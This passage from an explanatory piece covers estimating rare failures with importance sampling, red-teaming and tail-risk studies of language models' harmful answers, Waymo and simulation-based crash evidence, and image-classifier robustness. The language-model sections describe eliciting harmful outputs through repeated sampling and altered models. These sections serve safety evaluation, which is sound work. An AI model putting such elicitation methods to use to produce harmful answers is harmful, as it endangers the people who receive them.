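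As a standard precaution, the tester can use a defensive mixture, drawing a fixed share of her cases straight from P. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2, and a lucky hit on the advertisement in 1,000 tests would raise the estimate to 0.2% rather than 100%. The mixture limits how much a surprise can distort the estimate, but she still needs about 3 million natural cases for a good chance of seeing the advertisement failure. With fewer, she can bound the rate of failures she didn't anticipate. If 300,000 natural cases contain none, the rule of 3/n puts their rate below ten in a million. Adding the one in a million that she measured in fog gives a total of at most about 11 in a million. This is higher than the fog test alone would suggest, but much easier to defend because it also covers unanticipated failures.

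Arief and colleagues offer another way to get an upper limit. They train a classifier to mark out a region that contains every failure and possibly some harmless cases, then estimate the probability of the whole region. The region is guaranteed to contain every failure only if making conditions worse never turns a failure back into a success. This assumption is plausible for some hazards, but it would be false for a model that misreads a sign only at one particular distance.

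### What a test without weights can tell

Most stress tests have no weights, often because P(x), q(x) or both are unknown. For example, the search for the most harmful sticker position on a road sign provided neither.

Such a test can still prove that a failure exists, since one reproducible failure is enough, and it can compare severity. If two planners face the same 50 staged near-collisions, and the first hits the other car at 10 km/h while the second hits it at 40, a developer knows that the second fails worse in those situations. She can't tell how often either will crash on the road, because that also depends on how often such situations arise. A system that fails 1% of the time in a context that makes up a tenth of its use will fail there once in a thousand cases overall, but if the context comes up once in 10 million cases, the same 1% means one failure in a billion.

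In red teaming, testers search for prompts that make a language model misbehave. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding such a prompt doesn't show how often the model misbehaves. Testers can find failures so rare that no user would ever encounter them, and they can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

### Rare answers to ordinary questions

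Language models have a second source of rare failures because they generate text partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the figure rose from 1% to 27%. A test that asks each question once would therefore miss most of the requests that can produce a harmful answer.

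Importance sampling suits language models well because a model assigns a probability to every word it produces, so researchers can calculate P and q for any answer. They can't calculate the exact probability of a foggy night with a half-hidden stop sign. Angell and colleagues sampled from versions of each model altered to misbehave more often, then weighted the answers by how likely the original model was to produce them relative to the sampling distribution. They also mixed in the original model to satisfy the support condition. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

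An answer's weight can become very large because it is the product of the ratios for all the answer's tokens (words and word fragments). If the original model is just 10% more likely than the altered one to produce each token of a 100-token answer, the weight is 1.1^100, or nearly 14,000. Yang and colleagues designed their method to make failures more common while keeping the weights under control, and tested it on events as rare as one in a billion. In their most easily checked experiments, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events rarer than one in 10 million. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth. However, the models were small because checking the answers took so much computation.

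Other samplers fail in ways that are harder to notice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied methods that search for inputs that trigger a particular output. For the rarest outputs, these methods often found no such input and estimated a probability of zero. The rule of 3/n doesn't apply to these zeros because the searched inputs don't come from P. Another method they tested tends to overestimate. They argue that the better choice depends on whether missing a real failure is worse than investigating a false alarm.

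Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of a separate test distribution. They have the model write many answers at once and pause it at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem headed for a failure and drop some of the others. Copies of an answer split its weight equally, so ten copies of an answer with a weight of 1/100 each have a weight of 1/1,000. Poor guesses about where an answer is heading make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

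### Forecasting from a smaller test

All these methods estimate the risk of a question the tester already has. After release, users will ask millions of others, and some will be riskier than any in her test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how risky the worst of them will be. They take each question's elicitation probability p, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that among the riskiest questions, the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

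Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least one in 10,000. Written as powers of ten, these probabilities are 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If the straight line holds, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in queries. It reaches about −2.7 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and −1.8 for the riskiest in 100,000, a probability of about 1.7%. A developer who had asked each of her 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen no failures.

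Jones and colleagues tested the method with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, on Claude models that Anthropic has since replaced. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, this rose to 86%. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler curve fitted to all the queries. But its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large.

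Most of these tests measured the probability of one sentence written in advance, which is quick to compute but ignores every other way of giving the same dangerous information. Angell and colleagues propose their sampling method as a replacement for this measure. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword, and the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. However, with 100 to 500 answers per query, they could hardly measure probabilities far below 1%, which limited how large the errors could be.

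The forecasts also assume that queries in the test and after release come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues varied only the number of queries, by at most three orders of magnitude, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that users may find new uses for a model. If a model fails only in Portuguese and the test is in English, the ten highest scores give no sign of the problem, just as the tests in fog gave no sign of the advertisement. Replaying past conversations with a new model also cannot reveal failures that occur only in uses nobody has tried yet.

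Rewording a request can change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about belittling people because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer went from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. Brute-force testing could check the second figure but not the first. Using the risks of 30% of the reworded requests, they accurately predicted the worst cases among the remaining 70%. But the split was random, so nearly every request in the second group had several other versions of it in the first. Real users' questions may not have such close matches among the tested requests.

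## How do self-driving car developers combine real roads and staged danger?

In the mid-2010s, about 1.09 people died on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving. By the rule of 3/n, a developer would have needed to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its self-driving cars were no more dangerous than human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the US research institute RAND Corporation, made this argument, and *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. At the time, no developer had driven more than about 1.3 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have taken over 12 years to cover 275 million miles.

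A car exactly as safe as a human driver would probably fail this test, because it would average three deaths over 275 million miles and have only a 5% chance of none. Even a car with half the human death rate would pass only about 22% of the time. If the developer allows for some deaths and tries to show a 20% improvement, RAND's figure rises to 5 billion miles, over which human drivers would have about 55 deaths and the safer car about 44. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates assume a bell curve, which is inaccurate for low numbers of crashes. The criticism is fair, but the bell curve is a reasonable approximation at 44 deaths, so a better formula wouldn't solve the problem. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not show that the cars were safe before the public started using them.

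### What 271 million miles can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, nearly the distance in RAND's calculation. Most of those miles came after the service opened to the public, so they could not have informed the decision to launch. The full record is still the best evidence from natural driving. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about 3 instead of 58. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, or about 183 instead of 1,024. The counts include crashes that were another driver's fault.

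Deaths are still too rare for a comparison with human drivers. At the national rate in RAND's report, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would barely stand out from chance. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately.

The comparison depends on how well Waymo has estimated human crash rates. Some parts of a city are more dangerous than others, so Waymo applies the stratified correction to the human drivers, weighting their crash rate in each area by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. It also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without that assumption, the reduction in injury crashes would still be roughly 74%, rather than 82%. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's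 miles in California are now driven without a passenger, which could lower the injury count because an empty car has nobody inside to injure. But crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty seats probably explain little of the difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body independent of Waymo, reached a similar conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the overall reduction in crashes at 68%, and the reduction in crashes with injuries at 81%. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where it had driven few miles. The researchers had to judge which crashes an ordinary person would have reported to the police, and they kept only 22% of 736 reports from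 all companies. If they had counted twice as many of Waymo's crashes, the reduction would have been 36%. They could calculate a rate only for Waymo because the other companies don't publish their mileage.

Results from these miles may not apply to other driving conditions or later software. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven too little on freeways, and none of its large service areas gets much snow. The comparison also pools many software releases. If a new release introduces a fault, the 271 million miles driven with earlier releases won't reveal it, and no company can drive another 271 million miles before every update.

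### Traffic that turns dangerous at chosen moments

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, tried to get the same information from far fewer drives. They started with a model of natural traffic built from University of Michigan recordings of everyday driving. Every tenth of a second, the model assigns probabilities to 33 possible moves for each car around the tested one: a lane change to either side, or one of 31 levels of acceleration and braking. When the researchers drew all the surrounding cars' moves from these probabilities on a simulated two-lane highway, the tested car crashed about once in 6.3 million drives of 400 metres.

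They made crashes more common while changing as little of this traffic as possible. Most cars follow the natural probabilities throughout. At selected moments, one car may make a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the tested car. A formula called the criticality measure, which approximates the chance of a crash within the next second, determines which car and which move. A neural network then sets the probability of that move.

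Changing only a few moves also keeps the importance-sampling weights from becoming extreme. A drive's weight is the product of one ratio per step, just as a language model's answer has one ratio per token, and the ratio is 1 at every unchanged step. Suppose a driver in a certain position would naturally cut in once in 10,000 times, and the network raises this to once in 10. If the driver cuts in and a crash follows, with every other step unchanged, the crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

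The network is hard to train because in most drives hardly any move affects the result. Reinforcement learning makes moves more likely after they lead to a good result. Feng and colleagues call a state uncritical if the expected result is the same whichever move comes next. In such a state, the algorithm makes a move more or less likely depending on what else happened in the drive. These adjustments cancel out over many drives, but over a limited number they add noise that can obscure the few useful adjustments.

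Feng and colleagues therefore delete the uncritical states and connect the remaining ones, so that the result of a drive passes directly from each critical state back to the previous one. They call this dense reinforcement learning and prove that it leaves the average adjustment unchanged and never increases the variance of the adjustments. If the variance is about the same in all states, as it tends to be early in training, it falls in proportion to the number of steps removed.

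A simpler experiment showed how much it helps to discard uncritical steps. The researchers had a network control the eight cars nearest the tested one and rewarded it for every crash. Their method discarded 80.5% of the drives and 99.3% of all steps. The network learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data learned nothing useful. In one crash, a car cut in and forced the tested car to brake, which let a second car change lanes and cause a collision 2.8 seconds later. The method discarded the 28 uncritical steps in between, so training could connect the two moves directly.

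### A reward for precision

A network that simply causes as many crashes as possible would be a poor measuring instrument, because it could concentrate on one kind of crash and ignore the rest. For the actual test, Feng and colleagues gave each drive x the reward

r(x) = −h(x) · P(x)/q(x) · P(x)/b(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if the tested car crashes and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the drive's probability in natural traffic, and q(x) is its probability in the test the network is learning to run. The training drives come from a third distribution, b. Averaging the reward over drives from b gives −Σ P(x)² h(x)/q(x). Apart from the minus sign, this is the part of the importance sampling variance that depends on q, so a higher average reward means a more precise estimate. The penalty is largest for crashes that are fairly likely in natural traffic but very unlikely in the test.

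A drive without a crash gets a reward of zero, the highest possible. If the network generated its own training drives, it could improve its score by avoiding crashes that are hard to estimate, and those crashes would then be missing from its training data. When Feng and colleagues tried this, the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. They solved the problem by keeping b fixed. Because b makes the dangerous move 1% of the time and otherwise follows natural traffic, crashes keep appearing in the training data whatever the network does. The network can then reduce the penalty only by making those crashes more likely in its test.

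To estimate the crash rate to within about 30%, the researchers needed 190 million drives in natural traffic but an average of only 91,000 in staged traffic, 2,100 times fewer. The crash rate per drive was 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ in natural traffic and, before weighting, 3.21 × 10⁻³ in staged traffic, about 20,000 times higher. The reduction in drives is smaller than the increase in the crash rate because the staged crashes have unequal weights. The 190 million natural drives would contain about 30 crashes and the 91,000 staged ones about 290, so roughly ten staged crashes provide as much information as one natural crash. The reduction was similar on longer and wider highways and on a model of a busy German roundabout, and the same staged traffic worked for a second simulated car without retraining.

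After weighting, the staged crashes matched the natural ones in overall rate, type and severity. This check is looser than it sounds, because the 234 million natural drives that Feng and colleagues ran for comparison contained only about 37 crashes. That left the overall natural crash rate uncertain by about a quarter in either direction, and the rates for particular types of crash even more uncertain.

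### A real car among virtual ones

The researchers also tested a real car, a Lincoln fitted with open-source driving software, on two closed tracks in Michigan. The other cars existed only in a simulator, so a collision could not hurt anyone. The simulator tracked the Lincoln's position and made the virtual traffic respond to it. Reaching the same precision took 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one, compared with an estimated 25 million and 21 million in natural traffic.

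Those figures imply a roughly 100,000-fold saving, but they are not comparable with the simulation figures because the track tests used a simpler model of how people drive. The full traffic model would have required around 10,000 laps, too many for a university group. The Lincoln also received the virtual cars' positions by radio, so the tests could show that it planned badly around a car that cut in, but not that its cameras had failed to detect one.

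Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that the estimates have the same expected value as results from their model of natural traffic. If real drivers cut in twice as often as drivers in the model, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes could be half the real one and still count as unbiased. The model covers other vehicles and the shape of the road, but not weather. They say the model could include weather if someone collected the data. Until then, their method gives no information about crashes that happen only in fog, however many drives they run.

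### Elephants and dark traffic lights

The Waymo World Model, which Waymo announced in February 2026, can generate a much wider range of situations. It can replay past drives with a different decision and create scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, including a tornado, an elephant in the road and a flooded street with floating furniture. It can create such scenes because Waymo built it on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo then trained it further to produce both camera images and lidar data, which are the laser distance measurements its cars use. Engineers can type a request for snow or nightfall, move other road users, or change the road layout. They can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded.

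Developers can't weight these scenes as Feng's method does, because nobody knows how often a robotaxi will encounter an elephant or how likely the simulator is to generate one. They can therefore use the scenes to find failures worth fixing, but not to estimate a crash rate.

On 20 December 2025, two months before the announcement, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request human confirmation that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the traffic jams. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* describes videos of them stuck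 at intersections with their hazard lights on. Waymo suspended its San Francisco service and resumed it a day later.

Testing one car at one dark signal, however many times, would probably have missed this, because someone would always have been free to answer. Suppose the human staff can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day the cars send two a minute, and each gets an immediate reply. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by ten cars a minute and reaches 600 after an hour, even though each car has followed its instructions and the staff are working as fast as ever. The formulas for rare failures apply only when cases are independent, but here each request made the next car's wait longer.

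Driving on real roads had not exposed the problem either. Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked well in smaller outages. The company could have found the limit by simulating the whole fleet together or by sending staff many artificial requests at once, but only if someone had thought to vary the number of simultaneous requests.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. It also began revising its confirmation rules, which dated from the early days of the service, its emergency procedures, and its training for police and firefighters. Fewer confirmation requests shorten the queues but also reduce human checks. The 7,000 crossings only partly justify relying on the cars. Even if every crossing went perfectly, the rule of 3/n would allow a failure rate as high as about one in 2,300. Humans had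 also confirmed some of the crossings, and all 7,000 took place on the same day in the same city.

Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Reuters that the power cut was "just a shot across the bow" and that an earthquake would have been a real problem. He and Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, want companies to meet extra requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. The backlog supports their argument, since ten cars running the same software would not have caused one.

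### Closed lanes

Most of Waymo's published crash evidence comes from surface streets, but the company's most serious known problems in 2026 were on freeways. In June, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) reported that several cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways and called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the department acted because three cars had entered closed construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions and a fourth had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic.

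Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, both covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). One was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for failing to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, counts 11 entries into closed lanes, which Waymo said had caused no reported collisions or injuries.

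A crash count would therefore have missed the closed-lane problem. The developer has to record and examine dangerous behaviour that ends harmlessly, and records of such behaviour are among the most useful things a log of natural driving can provide. These situations are also ordinary, and a test team can stage them without a world model by closing a lane with a few cones or placing a police officer in an intersection. A developer that can generate an elephant with a world model may still not have tested every common arrangement of cones, signs and barriers.

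### Who takes the risk

Relying on public roads to discover problems can also endanger people who never agreed to take part in a test, such as workers in a closed lane, pedestrians and other drivers. Passengers at least choose to get in. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian. Regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually shut down.

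Developers can limit this exposure by expanding in stages. Waymo first drives in a new city with a specialist behind the wheel, then without one but only for employees, and finally for the public. This reduces the number of miles driven before the first problems appear, although limiting rides to employees doesn't make the car any safer for pedestrians.

The developers' strongest argument for accepting some risk is that human drivers are dangerous too. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than humans prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If Waymo's own estimate is right, keeping its service on closed tracks would have meant 841 more injury crashes. But the argument works only if the cars are safer when they are released, which Kalra and Paddock said test-driving could not establish in advance. The evidence from city streets has since favored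 Waymo, but it wasn't available during the first million miles and doesn't settle whether the cars are safe on freeways.

Simulation lets developers stage danger without endangering pedestrians, but a simulator might leave out a real danger or invent one that could never happen. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, warn that when software does badly against simulated aggressive drivers, the cause may be that those drivers move implausibly. They use recorded traffic instead. In one of their tests, they score about 45,000 recorded scenes by how demanding they are for the car, train on the easier ones and test on the most demanding 15%. Every movement in the test really happened, but the test excludes anything the recordings don't contain.

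Koopman makes a more fundamental criticism of world models in Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Cummings calls using simulated data both to build and to validate such models "the ultimate in hubris." Their concern applies directly to Waymo's design. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* explains that the software that drives the car, the simulator that tests it and the "Critic" that grades it all derive from the same underlying model. If that model misrepresents how a barrier marks a closed lane, the simulator could draw the barrier wrongly, the car could drive past it, and the Critic could fail to flag the error.

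Waymo has some protection against this. A separate system on the car checks each planned path before the car follows it, and the Critic also searches logs from real roads for poor driving. Engineers use those cases to create better alternatives for training, test the changes in simulation and release them after a safety review. Waymo says that no amount of simulation can replace experience from cars driving by themselves, so its position is closer to Koopman's than the exchange in Axios suggests.

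Waymo replied to the critics by pointing to its low crash rate. This is good evidence about the cars, but it doesn't show how much the simulator contributed or whether its tornadoes are realistic. Waabi, another developer, tests realism more directly by comparing how its software drives in a real situation and in a simulated copy. It reports a "realism score" of 99.7%. This comparison needs a real drive to copy, so it is hardest to do for the rare dangers that make simulation attractive.

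Waymo has also simulated real crashes, so the danger is known to be plausible. It reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But records of human crashes contain only human mistakes, so these tests can miss problems particular to self-driving cars, such as needing a remote operator's permission to cross an intersection.

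Developers still depend on driverless miles to learn about failures peculiar to driverless cars. Waymo has kept its cars off freeways while it works on the closed-lane problem. This protects other drivers and road workers, but it also stops the company from collecting the freeway miles it would need to compare its crash rate there with that of human drivers.

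## Does resistance to artificial image distortions carry over to real change?

Developers who test a car in simulated fog hope that software that handles it will also handle real fog. Checking this on the road is slow because they have to wait for fog. This kind of check is much easier with photographs, and researchers have compared hundreds of image classifiers on artificially distorted pictures and on pictures that differ for natural reasons.

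Most of these comparisons use ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 photographs for testing. ImageNet-C contains copies of the test photographs, each altered by one of 15 distortions, such as noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy JPEG compression, at one of five strengths. ImageNetV2 contains new, undistorted photographs of the same classes, collected by repeating the procedure that had produced the ImageNet test set.

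*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) reports that a wide range of classifiers were 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new photographs in ImageNetV2 than on the old ones, though the two sets should have been about equally easy. Part of the gap may come from a statistical bias in how ImageNetV2's creators chose the photographs. Researchers who corrected for that bias estimated a drop of only 3.6 points. According to Taori and colleagues, people recognise the objects in both sets about equally well, so an ideal classifier should too.

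### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues use an example to show why accuracy on shifted photographs is a poor measure of robustness. Model A gets 80% of ordinary photographs right and 75% of shifted ones, while model B gets 90% and 76%. B is probably the better model to use, since it scores higher on both sets. But its accuracy fell by 14 points in the shift and A's fell by only 5, so the method used to build A may be worth copying.

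To measure that something, they first worked out how well a model with a given ordinary accuracy normally does on the shifted photographs. They took 78 standard models, whose developers had trained them on ImageNet without trying to make them robust, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other. The points lie close to a straight line if each accuracy a is converted to log(a/(1 − a)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. On this scale, going from 98% to 99% counts for as much as going from 50% to 67%, since both roughly double the odds. Converted back to ordinary percentages, the line gives a function β, which predicts a model's shifted accuracy from its ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness of a model f is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

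ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary photographs and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted ones. Suppose standard models with 80% accuracy on the ordinary photographs usually reach 68% on the shifted ones, and those with 90% usually reach 80%. Then A has an effective robustness of 75 − 68 = 7 points, and B has 76 − 80 = −4 points.

A model can beat the prediction and still be worse than the one it replaced. Taori and colleagues therefore also calculate relative robustness, which compares a model f′ that has had some robustness treatment with the same model f before it:

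τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f)

If a developer had produced A by giving B special training, the relative robustness would be 75 − 76 = −1 point. The training would have lifted the model from below the line to well above it, but the developer would have been slightly better off without the training. A useful treatment has to both raise the model's position relative to the line and have positive relative robustness.

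### 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. These included 38 kinds of distortion, several sets of unaltered photographs, and adversarial attacks, which make small changes to each image that are chosen to make the tested model fail. Developers had tried to make 86 of the models robust, for example by training them on distorted images.

The standard models' ordinary accuracy predicted their accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and most of the robust models lay on or near the same trend line. Among the models with special training or extra data, the correlation between accuracy on distorted images and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.24, which means that one accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. For resistance to adversarial attacks, the correlation was −0.05. A model's score on distorted images therefore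 added very little to what ordinary accuracy already predicted about its performance on ImageNetV2.

Averaging over so many distortions could have hidden a few informative ones, so the researchers also checked them individually. Robustness to brightness changes was more informative than most. Its correlation with robustness on ImageNetV2 was 0.34, or 0.56 when the brightened images were saved to disk, which also subjected them to JPEG compression. But models trained on brightened images were not substantially more robust on new photographs. Training on images with altered colour saturation also helped little on video frames. When the researchers altered saturation, a standard model lost 12 points and a model trained on such images lost only 1, but on the video test they lost 19 and 18 points respectively.

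Earlier research on video had reported correlations of nearly 0.95 between resistance to colour distortions and performance across frames. Taori and colleagues found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. They attribute the difference partly to cleaner data and partly to their adjustment for ordinary accuracy. The adjustment matters because a better classifier tends to do better on everything, including distorted photographs and difficult video, so the two scores will rise together even if training on one doesn't improve the other.

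### Video frames and larger datasets

Video was a partial exception. The tests used two collections of clips in which neighbouring frames look almost identical to people. For the ordinary score, a classifier labels one frame from each clip. For the shifted score, it labels the frame it does worst on among those up to ten frames earlier or later. Adversarially trained models, which are trained on inputs chosen because the current model handles them badly, scored an average of 6.7 points above the prediction on one collection and 4.9 points above it on the other.

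This makes sense, because adversarial training teaches a model to keep its answer when pixels change slightly, as they do from one frame to the next. But the training also lowers ordinary accuracy considerably. On the hardest frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50 models were less accurate than a plain ResNet-50 by an average of 8.5 points on the first collection and 0.7 on the second. In the terms of the earlier example, they were above the line but still worse than the plain model.

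Larger training sets also helped, though only a little and not always. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes beat its predicted accuracy by 2.1 points, and several networks trained on a billion Instagram images beat theirs by 1.5. Another network, trained on 300 million images, scored slightly below its predicted accuracy. In the best case, according to Taori and colleagues, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from the expected 8.6 points to 7.5.

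The number of images alone doesn't seem to explain these gains. When the researchers trained models on smaller subsets of ImageNet, down to 1/32 of the images, accuracy fell on both test sets but the models stayed on the same line. The larger collections may have helped because they contain more varied pictures or better labels. Extra data may also start to improve robustness only in collections larger than ImageNet, which this experiment could not test.

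### Blurry photographs, paintings and French shops

Hendrycks and colleagues disagreed with an early version of these conclusions. They thought researchers had relied on too few natural shifts, and they collected new ones.

The closest match to ImageNet-C was a set of 1,000 blurry photographs that the researchers found on Flickr. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 58.7% of them and 65% of ImageNet-C's artificially blurred images. The researchers then trained the same network with two kinds of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. AugMix randomly combines simple changes, such as shifting an image or reducing its range of colours. DeepAugment, the researchers' own method, scrambles some of the internal values of a second network, built to compress or sharpen images, and then passes each photograph through it. The resulting pictures have strange colours and textures,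 but the objects in them are still recognisable.

With both methods together, the error on artificial blur fell by 20 points, to 45%, and the error on real blur fell by 7 points, to 51.7%, so about a third of the improvement carried over. Extra training data and larger networks also helped with both kinds of blur. Adversarial training made both errors worse, so a developer who tested it on ImageNet-C would have been right to expect worse results on real blur.

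A second test, ImageNet-R, contains 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos, embroideries and other depictions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 got 7.9% of ordinary photographs of these classes wrong and 63.9% of the depictions. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut the error on depictions to 53.2%. The error on ordinary photographs stayed at about 8%, so better general accuracy can't explain the improvement.

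Pretraining on ten times as many labelled photographs barely helped, with an error of 62.8%. Pretraining a larger network on a billion Instagram images cut its error from 57.5% to 24.2%. But people post a lot of artwork on Instagram, so a painting of a lighthouse, for example, may not have been unusual in that network's training data.

The third test used pictures of shopfronts from Google Street View. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise 20 types of business, such as bakeries and pharmacies, from pictures taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019 with a new camera. They then changed the camera, the year or the country, one at a time. The error rate was 27.2% on more pictures from the same source, 28.6% with an older camera, about 28% on pictures from earlier years, and 56.7% on pictures from France. AugMix reduced the French figure only to 55.4%, and DeepAugment raised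 it to 59.1%.

The photographs came with records of place, date and camera, so the researchers could compare the effects of camera and country separately without altering any images. Country had a far larger effect than camera. The researchers can't tell which difference between French and North American shops caused the errors, although they mention architecture and shopfront design.

### Matching the distortion to the change

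The two groups' measurements barely conflict, but they drew opposite conclusions because each emphasised different natural shifts. Hendrycks and colleagues call their results on blur and paintings a "resounding validation" of artificial tests, a claim that is hard to reconcile with their own results in France. Taori and colleagues later added DeepAugment to their comparison. Combined with AugMix, it beat the prediction on ImageNet-R by as much as 11.2 points, but DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or on ObjectNet, the test set of objects in varied scenes.

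Training on distorted images seems to help when the natural change damages the same features of an image. A blur filter removes fine detail, as a badly focused lens does. DeepAugment scrambles textures, so a network trained on its images has to rely more on shape, which a line drawing of a dog preserves. No filter in these experiments reproduces geographic differences, such as those between an American pharmacy and a French one. It is also hard to choose a distortion that resembles the change in ImageNetV2, because there is no obvious difference between its photographs and the original ones.

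One result from video fits this explanation well. A ResNet-50 trained on JPEG-compressed images scored 6.3 points higher than a plain one on frames from YouTube, and online video is heavily compressed. But researchers came up with the explanation after seeing most of the results. To use it, a developer would have to say in advance which distortions resemble the change she expects.

Someone testing a model without knowing what change to expect can at least avoid testing the same weakness repeatedly. In *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021) looked for a systematic way to do this. They started with 40 distortions and measured how much each pair overlaps. To compare noise with blur, for example, they trained one copy of a network on noisy images, one on blurred images and one on clean images. The two distortions overlap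 if training on noise also helps with blur, and vice versa.

The 40 distortions fell into six groups. Five each contained mostly one type: blurs, lighting changes, colour changes, fine-grained damage such as noise, or movements such as rotation. The sixth was a mixture. The researchers assembled thousands of small tests from these groups and compared 21 models' scores on each test with their scores on five natural test sets, including ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2. Tests with six distortions from only two groups had an average correlation of 0.67 with the natural results. The average rose to 0.72 for tests with one distortion from each of the six groups, and to 0.75 with three from each. ImageNet-C and a related older test averaged between 0.65 and 0.70. Tests that favoured some groups over others also had lower correlations.

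All these correlations are far higher than the 0.24 that Taori and colleagues found, mainly because Laugros and colleagues recorded how many points each model lost without subtracting the loss that its ordinary accuracy would predict. They say they checked that the models' ordinary accuracies were comparable, but the models ranged from ResNet-18, which gets about 70% of ImageNet right, to much larger networks that get around 80%. If weaker models lose more on every test, losses on artificial and natural tests will be correlated even if no robustness training carries over.

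This weakens the claim that any of the tests predicts natural robustness, but the comparison between narrow and broad tests is still useful because all the tests were run on the same models. Breadth did not always help. ImageNet-C and the related older test predicted losses on ImageNetV2 better than the broad selections did, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

### How a test wears out

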